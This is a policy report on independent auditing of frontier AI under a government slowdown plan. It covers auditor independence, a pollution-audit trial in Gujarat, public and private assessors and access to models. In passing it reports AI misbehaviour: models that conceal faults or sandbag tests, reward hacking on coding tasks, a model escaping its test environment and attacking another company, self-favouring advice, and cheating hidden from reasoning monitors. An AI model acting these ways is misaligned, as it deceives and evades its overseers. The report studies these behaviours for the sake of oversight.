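# Independent Auditing and Risk Assessment of Frontier AI under a Government Plan to Buy Time

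## Why a government that slows AI development needs outside assessors

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. This report calls these companies developers. An assessor is any person or organization outside the developer that tests its models, practices or claims. Assessors can be government institutes, private audit firms or nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own.

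*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for organising such work, describes auditing as outsiders with secure access to non-public information verifying developers' claims about safety and security, and measuring their systems and practices against standards. The paper says that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

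Customers, investors and the public can all use an assessor's findings. A government that has decided to slow AI development would need them continually.

### Buying time

Buying time means using state power to slow the most dangerous AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Its proponents fear that AI development could quickly lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically everything. This could happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which do the research faster still. The safety research is mostly about alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals and habits its makers intended.

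In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo explained why he thinks a delay of a few months would not be enough. A model that understands its own situation may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so a developer's current tests may not reveal them. Developers may have to stop and restart training with a different design, perhaps several times. Companies in a race also skip some known fixes. For example, they train models on coding tasks, some of which have no honest solution, so the model can earn its reward only by cheating. A company with more time would remove those tasks. Kokotajlo suspects that even a decade would not be enough if humans alone did the research.

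### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in July 2026 published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year plan for buying time. The group's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The story stays close to the present until the US election of 2028, in which AI is the main issue. The new president then has five options:

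- Plan D: let the companies race.
- Plan C: regulate a little, and use up the few months of lead that the United States has over China.
- Plan B: do the same while sabotaging Chinese projects.
- Plan S: shut development down.
- Plan A: make a deal with China.

The group also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D. Talks with China fail in all three. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

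He summed up the deal in four principles. First, the two governments buy time by prohibiting rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves each year at roughly its historic pace. Second, they require total research transparency, so nearly all frontier research becomes public, while model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customers' data stay secret. Third, they let AI spread broadly, so that several companies in several countries reach similar levels and nobody holds a monopoly. Fourth, they keep progress reversible by letting each side destroy the computing capacity the other has built since signing if the deal collapses, which would put both roughly back where they started. Each government, rather than a world regulator, regulates its own companies, and each can check on the other's. To allow these checks, the chips sit in declared data centres, which are licensed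 sites that the other side may inspect.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models. They do so inside monitored data centres and under a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable a new model may be. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of top human experts and set AIs of that level to work on alignment.

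Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly than that. Arms control agreements decay; the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A hidden project with a small share of the world's chips could become dangerous after a little over a decade. Chips and methods also keep improving, so people will eventually be able to train a dangerous model on modest hardware.

A moving ceiling makes more work for assessors than a ban would. Under a ban, inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is training a large new model. Plan A allows many training runs, so assessors have to determine whether each new model falls below the ceiling and, before each increase, whether the current level has proved safe.

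Plan A's authors put the chance that anything like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Much smaller plans would also give assessors a job. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sketches a domestic version in which companies must devote a minimum share of their computing capacity to safety work. Third-party auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares, and the government would learn to measure capabilities itself so that it could adjust the minimum. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) relies on auditors the most. It argues that both countries could simply give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies,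 rather than wait for the futuristic cheat-proof technology that sceptics say a deal with China requires.

### Why the developers' word is not enough

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), quotes at length one episode in the scenario that involves outside assessors. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, a way of making models that keep learning on the job. The commercial value would be huge. But the case for each model's safety rests on studies done before its release, which don't cover the model as it changes and picks up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and "third party risk assessors" want it banned. After the two presidents bargain and threaten, both countries ban it. The Americans could take a position only because people outside the company had seen the research and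 understood it.

Today, outside assessors would see little of what happens inside AI companies. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) was written by a METR employee who had just run a study of the risk that developers lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it hoped to publish bore on that risk, so it sent narrow questions and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they chose before publication. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they know of any unlocked doors.

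A government has powers that METR lacks. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) points out that the US government can already inspect data centres and commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act. But someone still has to know which records to demand and how to interpret them, and many of the people with that knowledge work for developers. The Planned Obsolescence author thinks researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise.

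A developer's own expert has a conflict of interest when she judges whether a new model exceeds the ceiling. If she concludes that it does, her employer cannot sell the model or must weaken it first, while a competitor whose expert was more lenient can go ahead and sell. She may also hold shares in the company. The sums are large. The AI Futures Project expects its policies, above all research transparency, to cut AI companies' profits dramatically compared with an unregulated race. Rivals' researchers have conflicts of interest too, because they gain from a harsh verdict on a competitor and from a mild one on any practice their own firm shares, so the Planned Obsolescence author seems too generous in saying that they have the best incentives.

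This can go wrong even if nobody lies. In the scenario's appendix on failure modes, as the essay site Algorism summarises it, the imagined disasters come from people who had the evidence in front of them. Decision-makers are biased towards their own success, so they approve safety arguments whose risks they underestimate. Regulators continue to defer too much to the companies.

Market incentives encourage developers to fix faults that customers notice, and the best argument against the need for outside assessors relies on this. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that companies will keep improving alignment and control because both are useful properties in a product. These incentives help much less with faults that a model conceals, or with harm to people who are not customers. In the July 2026 incident that Kokotajlo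 discussed with 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's AI broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

ARI, a US policy group, argues that if companies define safety on their own terms, there are no standards. It wants the government itself to test each developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset. Accredited private firms might assist later, but only the government would impose binding consequences. A government examiner is also an outside assessor, because it is not part of the developer.

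### Four questions for an assessor

A government that is buying time needs to know what a given model can do, how risky a given company is, whether the company obeys the rules, and whether what it says is true.

A model's capabilities determine whether it is above or below the ceiling. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. But even good tests become outdated as models improve. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that METR has more or less stopped publishing scores for the length of task that AI can complete, because the newest models are too capable for its set of tasks.

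The risk a company poses depends on more than its model, because the same model is more dangerous when a company handles it carelessly. An assessor would want to know who could steal the weights and who monitors the models while they do the company's research. Much of this concerns internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public knows the model exists. The AI Futures Project wants to limit the gap between the models that employees use and those available to everyone else, a proposal that even the critical paper *Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes.

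Whether a company is obeying the rules depends on what they are, such as a ban on a training method, a quota of computing capacity or a duty to publish. The truth of its statements is a separate matter, as an example from the METR study shows. All four companies stated that their models do not think in "neuralese", internal representations that people cannot read, rather than in written English. If true, this is reassuring, because overseers can search written reasoning for signs that a model is plotting. Many developers have also stated that they intend not to put too much training pressure on this reasoning, for fear of making it less reliable as evidence. Several of them presumably meant this but later reported, according to Planned Obsolescence, that they had trained on it by accident.

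A company can follow the rules and be open about its work and still use an unsafe method. In the 2031 episode, the company broke no rule and hid nothing, but American assessors still thought its method was too dangerous to use.

Four terms for the work itself are easy to confuse:

- An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Kokotajlo describes one in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help choose between a better-paid job and one that the asker cared about more. In some runs the better-paying employer was Anthropic and in others OpenAI. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when it was at Anthropic.
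- A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm is, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The American assessors made one about continual learning, which no rule yet forbade.
- An audit is a check of a model, practice or claim against stated criteria, ending in a finding that others can rely on. Suppose the law reserves 80 percent of a developer's computing capacity for serving customers and leaves 20 percent for research, a split that Kokotajlo offers as an example. An auditor reads the usage records, finds 31 percent going to research and reports a breach. She does not have to decide how dangerous the research was.
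- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Alexander outlines one for the expert-level AIs of the 2030s, which may not be fully aligned. The data centre's connection is so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, guards search people for storage drives, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do.

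The developer would normally write the safety case, and the assessor would try to find flaws in it. The assessor can easily check some of its premises, for example by measuring the connection or trying to walk out with a drive. It is much harder to establish whether the monitoring AIs would catch a clever model trying to deceive them, and the safety case relies on evaluations for that.

### Those who reject the premise

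Plenty of serious people think that no government should buy time in this way, or that it should do far more.

Some expect progress to be slow. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, one of many critics whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who do not. Ramez Naam argues that the returns to AI research diminish too steeply for an intelligence explosion, and he calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, prefers the usual trial and error outside a few areas such as biosecurity, and fears what states would do with the means of control. In response to the doubts about speed, Kokotajlo says that people have kept announcing limits to deep learning and AI has kept passing them within a couple of years. The past growth he cites is good evidence, but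 it is still an inference that the growth will continue all the way to superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepts that inference and says that anyone who does not should oppose Plan A outright. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a middle position, calling for the United States to prepare for a slowdown while remaining uncertain whether the benefits would outweigh the downsides.

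Even so, Naam favours third-party audits. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says he does not know which camp is right. He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Both camps would need someone they trust to say when a trigger that concerns what AI can do had been met.

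Others think that no deal with China would hold, or that none is possible. *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most careful version of this case. Plan A describes in detail how each side can see and destroy the other's computing capacity, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction. China may also see no need for such an invasive deal, since its models trail America's by only about eight months and it leads in batteries, robots and many other areas. Kokotajlo answered that he would gladly adopt a better decision procedure if someone proposed one, and that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. He conceded that China's motive weakens if it catches up. Better assessors would not remove this objection, because they can tell each government what the other's companies are doing but cannot make the two governments agree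 on what to forbid. The objection is much weaker against a slowdown that one country imposes on its own developers.

The last group want a full halt. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to converge on wrong answers and to push on when they should back off. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. The AI Futures Project chose against a shutdown (Plan S) because they believe it would be unstable and hard to win support for. They don't hold that view firmly, and in the discussion under the project's announcement, Kokotajlo conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". In their version of Plan S, existing models stay in use, but somebody would still have to check that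 nobody was training a new one.

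## Choosing an assessor that developers do not control

An organization can be legally separate from a developer and still depend on it. The developer may choose the assessor from several candidates, pay its fees and decide each year whether to renew its contract. It may also supply the model access that the assessor needs to do its work. An assessor in that position can make its assessment useless without lying, by asking slightly easier questions or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

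### Five questions about independence

A government can put the same five questions to any candidate:

1. Who appoints the assessor, who pays it, and who can dismiss it? The worst answer is "the developer" to all three. It helps to forbid pay that depends on the result, but as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, an auditor may still think that its next contract or its continued access depends on a favourable finding.
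2. Who controls the text of the report? A developer should be able to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of real secrets, but it should have no power to approve the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests recording the developer's objections together with the auditor's answers, so that readers can see what the two disputed.
3. What else does the assessor sell, and what do its people own? A firm that also sells the developer consulting has a second income to protect. Shares are a particular difficulty in AI because so many of the experts hold them. The paper's compromise is that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, while everyone else on the team discloses theirs. Former employees of a private company often can't sell at short notice even if they want to.
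4. Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next? Finance and information security use cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between an auditor and the companies it audits. So few people understand frontier AI that a long period might leave nobody to do the work. A recent employee could instead work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor with no such ties.
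5. Does it need the developer's goodwill? An assessor that charges nothing may still need access to models, prompt answers from busy engineers and an invitation to come back next year. A legal right of access removes most of this dependence.

It helps to ask what would happen to the assessor the day after a damaging report, and who would decide. Hardly any candidate will do well on all five questions, but the answers show which weaknesses the government would have to accept and which it could fix by changing the terms of the work.

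### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that these terms matter comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditing in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around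 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
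- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would not stand out. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They were most at risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far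 above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found more truthful reporting under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A government choosing an assessor should therefore put at least as much effort into the terms of the work as into judging the candidates' character.

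The trial tested the four parts only as a package, so it doesn't show what random assignment would achieve alone. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Plants could undo the effect of higher pay with side payments if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would do little if auditors still had to win clients, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit. This reasoning is persuasive, but the researchers offer separate evidence only for accuracy pay, and that evidence is not experimental.

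### The same conflict in credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest when the borrower pays for the rating, so this problem is not limited to small firms under a weak regulator.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of this conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

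Griffin and Tang's result is the more troubling for AI, where people often treat expertise as the scarce resource. The agency had people who could judge the products better, but their judgement didn't prevail in the ratings.

Governments have mostly responded by supervising auditors more closely while still letting clients choose and pay them. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but that proposal failed. When Duflo and colleagues published their trial in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. So the design that worked in Gujarat has good experimental support but had no long record of use, at least at that time.

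### What an adverse finding costs

A simple calculation shows how large the pressure can be. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $5 million a year, and the firm expects to keep the contract for five more years. It then discovers a serious breach. It believes that reporting the breach would add 30 percentage points to its chance of dismissal. The expected cost of an honest report is

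0.30 × 5 × $5 million = $7.5 million.

This treats the whole fee as a loss. The firm would lose less if it could move its staff to other work, and a reputation for honesty might win it other clients.

Suppose the government now re-checks 20 percent of audits, as in Gujarat, and a firm caught filing a false pass loses its licence and with it the remaining $25 million. A false pass then has an expected cost of 0.20 × $25 million, or $5 million, which is still $2.5 million less than the cost of reporting honestly. To make honest reporting cheaper, the government would have to re-check more than 30 percent of audits and catch every false pass among them.

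Under random assignment at fixed pay, the developer can't dismiss the firm or reduce its fee. An honest report therefore costs the firm nothing, while a false pass still costs it $5 million, so even a modest rate of re-checking is enough to deter false passes.

The calculation leaves out individual auditors' careers. An engineer who hopes to work for the developer next year may judge it leniently whatever happens to her firm's contract, so the fourth question, about where staff go next, needs a separate answer even when the government controls the money.

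### From 473 plants to about five developers

A government could copy most of the Gujarat system. Suppose it charges five frontier developers $6 million a year each. That makes a pool of $30 million, enough for five audits at $5 million each, with $5 million left for re-checks. The developers would still fund the work, but none could withhold payment over a report it disliked. In Gujarat the researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the trial doesn't show how companies would react to a levy.

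Having so few developers makes it harder for an audit firm to be financially independent of them. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited all five developers and did nothing else would get, on average, 20 percent of its income from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI might need a higher threshold, or audit firms that also have clients outside frontier AI. If the firm were paid from a pool, it would no longer depend on each developer for income, but it would depend on whoever runs the pool.

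Random assignment also protects less when there are few auditors. If only three teams in the country can do the work, a developer has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Before each random draw, the government would have to exclude teams that lack the right skills or have a conflict of interest, which might leave only one. The officials who decide the exclusions would then in effect be choosing the assessor. Training more teams would improve independence even if the existing ones had enough staff to do every audit.

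Re-checks work best on measurements. A pollution reading has a right answer, and the engineering colleges could take it again. A second team can also repeat an evaluation on the same version of a model with the same tools. But it can't re-measure a conclusion such as "the risk from this company's internal use of AI is low". The nearest equivalent would be to give the second team the evidence without the first team's conclusion and see whether it reaches the same view. This requires auditors to record their procedures, their evidence and the reasoning behind their main judgements, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

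The large number of plants also let the researchers see, across hundreds of reports, that suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Five reports a year are too few to reveal such a pattern, so a government overseeing frontier AI can't rely on statistics to expose a lenient auditor and has to examine each audit closely.

### Public and private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the auditing in nine industries: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. It divides every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

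Government bodies tended to do more of this work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive, or a few large companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

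Applying this pattern to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies and specialists they appoint directly run the most sensitive model tests, including those that examine a model's internal workings or check for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs.

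The study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work, so it is weak evidence that copying the pattern would make AI safer. Its rating of AI is also very uncertain. The researchers rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as potential harm, cost of checking and market concentration, and averaged the ratings. Accounting scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. For advanced AI they gave a range from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of that range is slightly below the score for defence contractors' cybersecurity, and the top is above every other industry in the study. A government that has chosen to slow AI development has in effect decided that the risks are near the top of the range, so it would be inconsistent to leave the critical tests to firms that the developers select.

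Security audits need a more cautious division of work than the general recommendation suggests. In a slowdown, an important question is whether a foreign state could steal a model's weights, and a report that answers it in detail would help thieves. Stein and colleagues make an exception for certain security audits that involve dangerous information, and this exception seems to cover audits of how a company protects its most capable models.

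A public assessor in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff, according to researchers who based their estimate on staffing at other regulators. They estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration has about 1,800 staff in comparable work and the medical device regulator about 1,200. They scaled these numbers by revenue to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, which gave 600 to 900 staff at aviation's ratio and 100 to 200 at the ratio for medical devices. The researchers call the estimates rough, and the revenue figure dates from 2024. Collecting the evidence on a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors.

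The main candidates compare as follows:

| Assessor | Who appoints and pays | Main weakness | Most suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government | Political pressure; slow hiring | Sensitive model tests; judging whether a model is below the ceiling |
| Federally funded research centre | A sponsoring agency | Depends on that agency | Classified tests; re-checks |
| Nonprofit | Its own board and donors | Often needs developers' goodwill | New methods; public reports |
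| Private firm | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | Wants repeat business | Governance, routine security and standard tests |
| Rival developer | Itself | Gains or loses from the verdict | Suggesting tests; finding flaws in methods |

The best-known government institutes are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). No developer pays either institute or can dismiss it. But both have tested models mainly under voluntary agreements, so their access depends largely on developers' goodwill. Legal powers would fix that. Pay and hiring would be harder to fix, since developers want the same people. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts whom a public body can call on at short notice.

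Private operators run federally funded research centres, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for the government under long contracts. These centres can do classified work, and federal rules limit how far they can compete for other government contracts, so they have less other business to pursue. They are more useful for checking a company than for checking the agency that sponsors them.

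Private firms are the easiest assessors to expand, but also the most exposed to the conflict of interest that the Gujarat researchers found. Today developers and assessors usually negotiate confidential contracts one at a time. Standard terms for access, publication and payment would make it harder for a developer to shop for the most lenient firm. But a developer could still choose the firm with the most lenient reputation, so the government should also assign firms to developers.

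Rival developers have the expertise to audit each other but also a stake in the verdict. They can contribute more safely if the audit separates designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Researchers from several companies can propose tests and criticise the methods, while a public body collects and judges the evidence. If a rival's employee has to help collect evidence, she should work on a defined question for a lead auditor who has no such conflict of interest. The lead auditor may still end up merely approving that employee's work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings makes him or her responsible for them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from finance that such signatures improve results.

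### How METR and others handle money

METR shows how far a nonprofit can reduce its dependence on developers without any legal power. It is funded by donations, and says on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a large amount of free model use, measured in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), for evaluations, research and engineering.

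In an undated fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said the organization was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. She listed free model access as another conflicting incentive. METR no longer accepts these donations, but it still gets free model access.

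METR relies on developers for free tokens and access to unreleased models, and they could withdraw either. Losing a developer's free tokens would raise METR's costs or force it to do less research. A government could easily remove this pressure by buying the tokens with money from the same pool that pays for audits, but no amount of money will buy access to unreleased models from an unwilling company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with four developers, METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an assessor with a legal right to return the next year would have had much less reason to accommodate the companies.

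Barnes's post also mentions the competition for staff. METR needs people who could otherwise work for AI developers, which offer very high pay. An assessor that refuses the companies' money therefore needs donors willing to match at least part of that pay. Without them, it may stay independent but lack the skill to find problems.

Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, has made the opposite choice about fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These are good rules for honest people to follow, but they don't remove the $7.5 million problem,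 because a paying client can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, does some paid work and lists it on its *Support Us* page. The list includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. This disclosure lets a government keep Epoch AI off assessments where its past work might create a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the paid work itself more independent.

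A government can assign these organizations, pay them and guarantee their access. Most of the differences between their funding policies then stop mattering, so the government doesn't have to decide which policy is the most virtuous.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States took a step towards government testing on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a classified process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

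The order's "trusted partners" are organizations that get early access to a covered model in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. They are not approved auditors, a role the order does not create. The government and the developer choose them together. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a guide for companies by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government.

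Some of these partners will probably find and report faults in the models, which would be valuable. But a government shouldn't count their work as an independent assessment. The developer helps to select the partners, and they benefit from early access that they would like to have again, so they fail the first and last of the five questions.

The NSA does much better on both appointment and pay, since no developer controls either. But participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expects in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the arrangement could become something companies feel they have to follow. This might happen, but a plan to buy time couldn't depend on it. The order also concerns cyber capabilities, so its threshold wouldn't necessarily cover a model that was dangerous because it could deceive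 its overseers or speed up AI research.

Another objection to having one body both set a standard and verify that models meet it is that the body may not catch its own mistakes. If the NSA chooses a poor test, its verification will repeat the mistake. If a model it judged to be below the threshold later causes serious harm, the agency has to decide whether its own threshold was wrong. Because the process is classified, few outsiders could point out the error first. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy institute, noted that the order leaves open how the government will determine which models it covers.

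But the same people often understand both the risk and the test best, and splitting the work can cause delay and confusion. In aviation, public bodies are deeply involved in both writing the rules and judging compliance. The objection to a combined role is therefore stronger when nobody else examines the work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the readings were never the regular auditors of the plants in the trial. Under a similar arrangement, a second body with cleared staff would repeat some of the NSA's tests and review the threshold. The order already gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which could perhaps lead that review.

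### When the government wants a good report

Like developers, a government can have its own reasons to prefer favorable assessments. It may fund a national AI project, use the models in its armed forces, or want its own companies to stay ahead of another country's. If it has negotiated a slowdown, its leaders will want to say that the slowdown is working. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order also aims to enhance American "global AI dominance" and to get the best technology into use quickly. An official who reports that a leading American model is unsafe is therefore giving her own employer unwelcome news.

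The five questions also work with "government" in place of "developer". The agency that runs a state-backed project should not appoint the project's assessor, set its budget or be able to abolish it. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss them. An AI assessor could have similar protection, with a budget fixed for several years. Without that protection, the $7.5 million calculation would also apply to an assessor whose client is a minister.

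Control of the text also becomes more important, because a government, unlike a company, can classify an embarrassing report. This undermines one of the main reasons for trusting public bodies. Stein and colleagues rate them as potentially highly independent because of public scrutiny, which is difficult when the public can't see the results. One protection would be to require the assessor to send its full report to the agency and to cleared members of the legislature at the same time, and to publish an unclassified conclusion that the agency can't edit.

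Assessors from another country can be useful because they have different loyalties. Under a deal like Plan A, Chinese inspectors would have no reason to play down an American project's dangers. They might exaggerate them, though, and the Americans would limit what the inspectors could see. An organization with several sources of money has a weaker form of this independence. METR receives funding from the UK's AISI and has a technical contract with the European AI Office, neither of which gives the US government leverage over it. If METR assessed a project backed by the British government, the AISI money would be a conflict of interest that it should disclose.

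For a slowdown within one country, the best arrangement is probably two assessors with different funders, such as a government institute and a nonprofit. Each would test the same model and publish its own conclusion. If they disagreed, the government would have to explain publicly which one it believed. This arrangement costs more and lets more people see confidential information. It may also be impossible for a secret military project, where every assessor needs a clearance from the same government. In that case, the second opinion would have to come from a different part of the state, such as a research centre whose sponsor has no role in the project and doesn't share in its budget.

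## Getting access to confidential information and protecting it

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is too weak at hacking to break into a well-defended company. An assessor checking this claim might have anything from a customer account to a desk in the developer's offices. Greater access lets her conclude more, but every kind of access leaves some questions open.

### Six kinds of access

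An assessor who can use only the public product can test a claim that the model is unable to break into computer networks by asking it to break into a practice one. If it succeeds, the claim is false. If it refuses, she can't tell whether it lacks the skill, has learned to refuse, or was blocked by a separate filter. The developer may also change the product the following week. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025.

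The filters are usually classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. If the developer switches them off, the assessor gets much closer to measuring the model's own skill, which is what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. A failure still doesn't prove the model lacks the skill. It might succeed with better tools or more attempts, or it might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. To learn whether the safeguards work, she has to repeat the tests with the filters on.

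Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but products often show customers only a summary. The raw reasoning can reveal that a model failed deliberately or recognised that it was being tested. But innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that the model was trying its best. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model may intend to cheat without saying so in its reasoning, which makes the cheating harder for monitors to detect.

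Access to the weights lets an assessor briefly train the model on hacking tasks to bring out hidden skills, and look inside it for signs of sandbagging. Auditors call partial access to a model's internals "gray-box" and full access "white-box". White-box access gives the best evidence about what one model can do, although researchers can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights. White-box access to one model also reveals nothing about the developer's other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this problem portfolio blindness. For example, an auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier version that only staff use.

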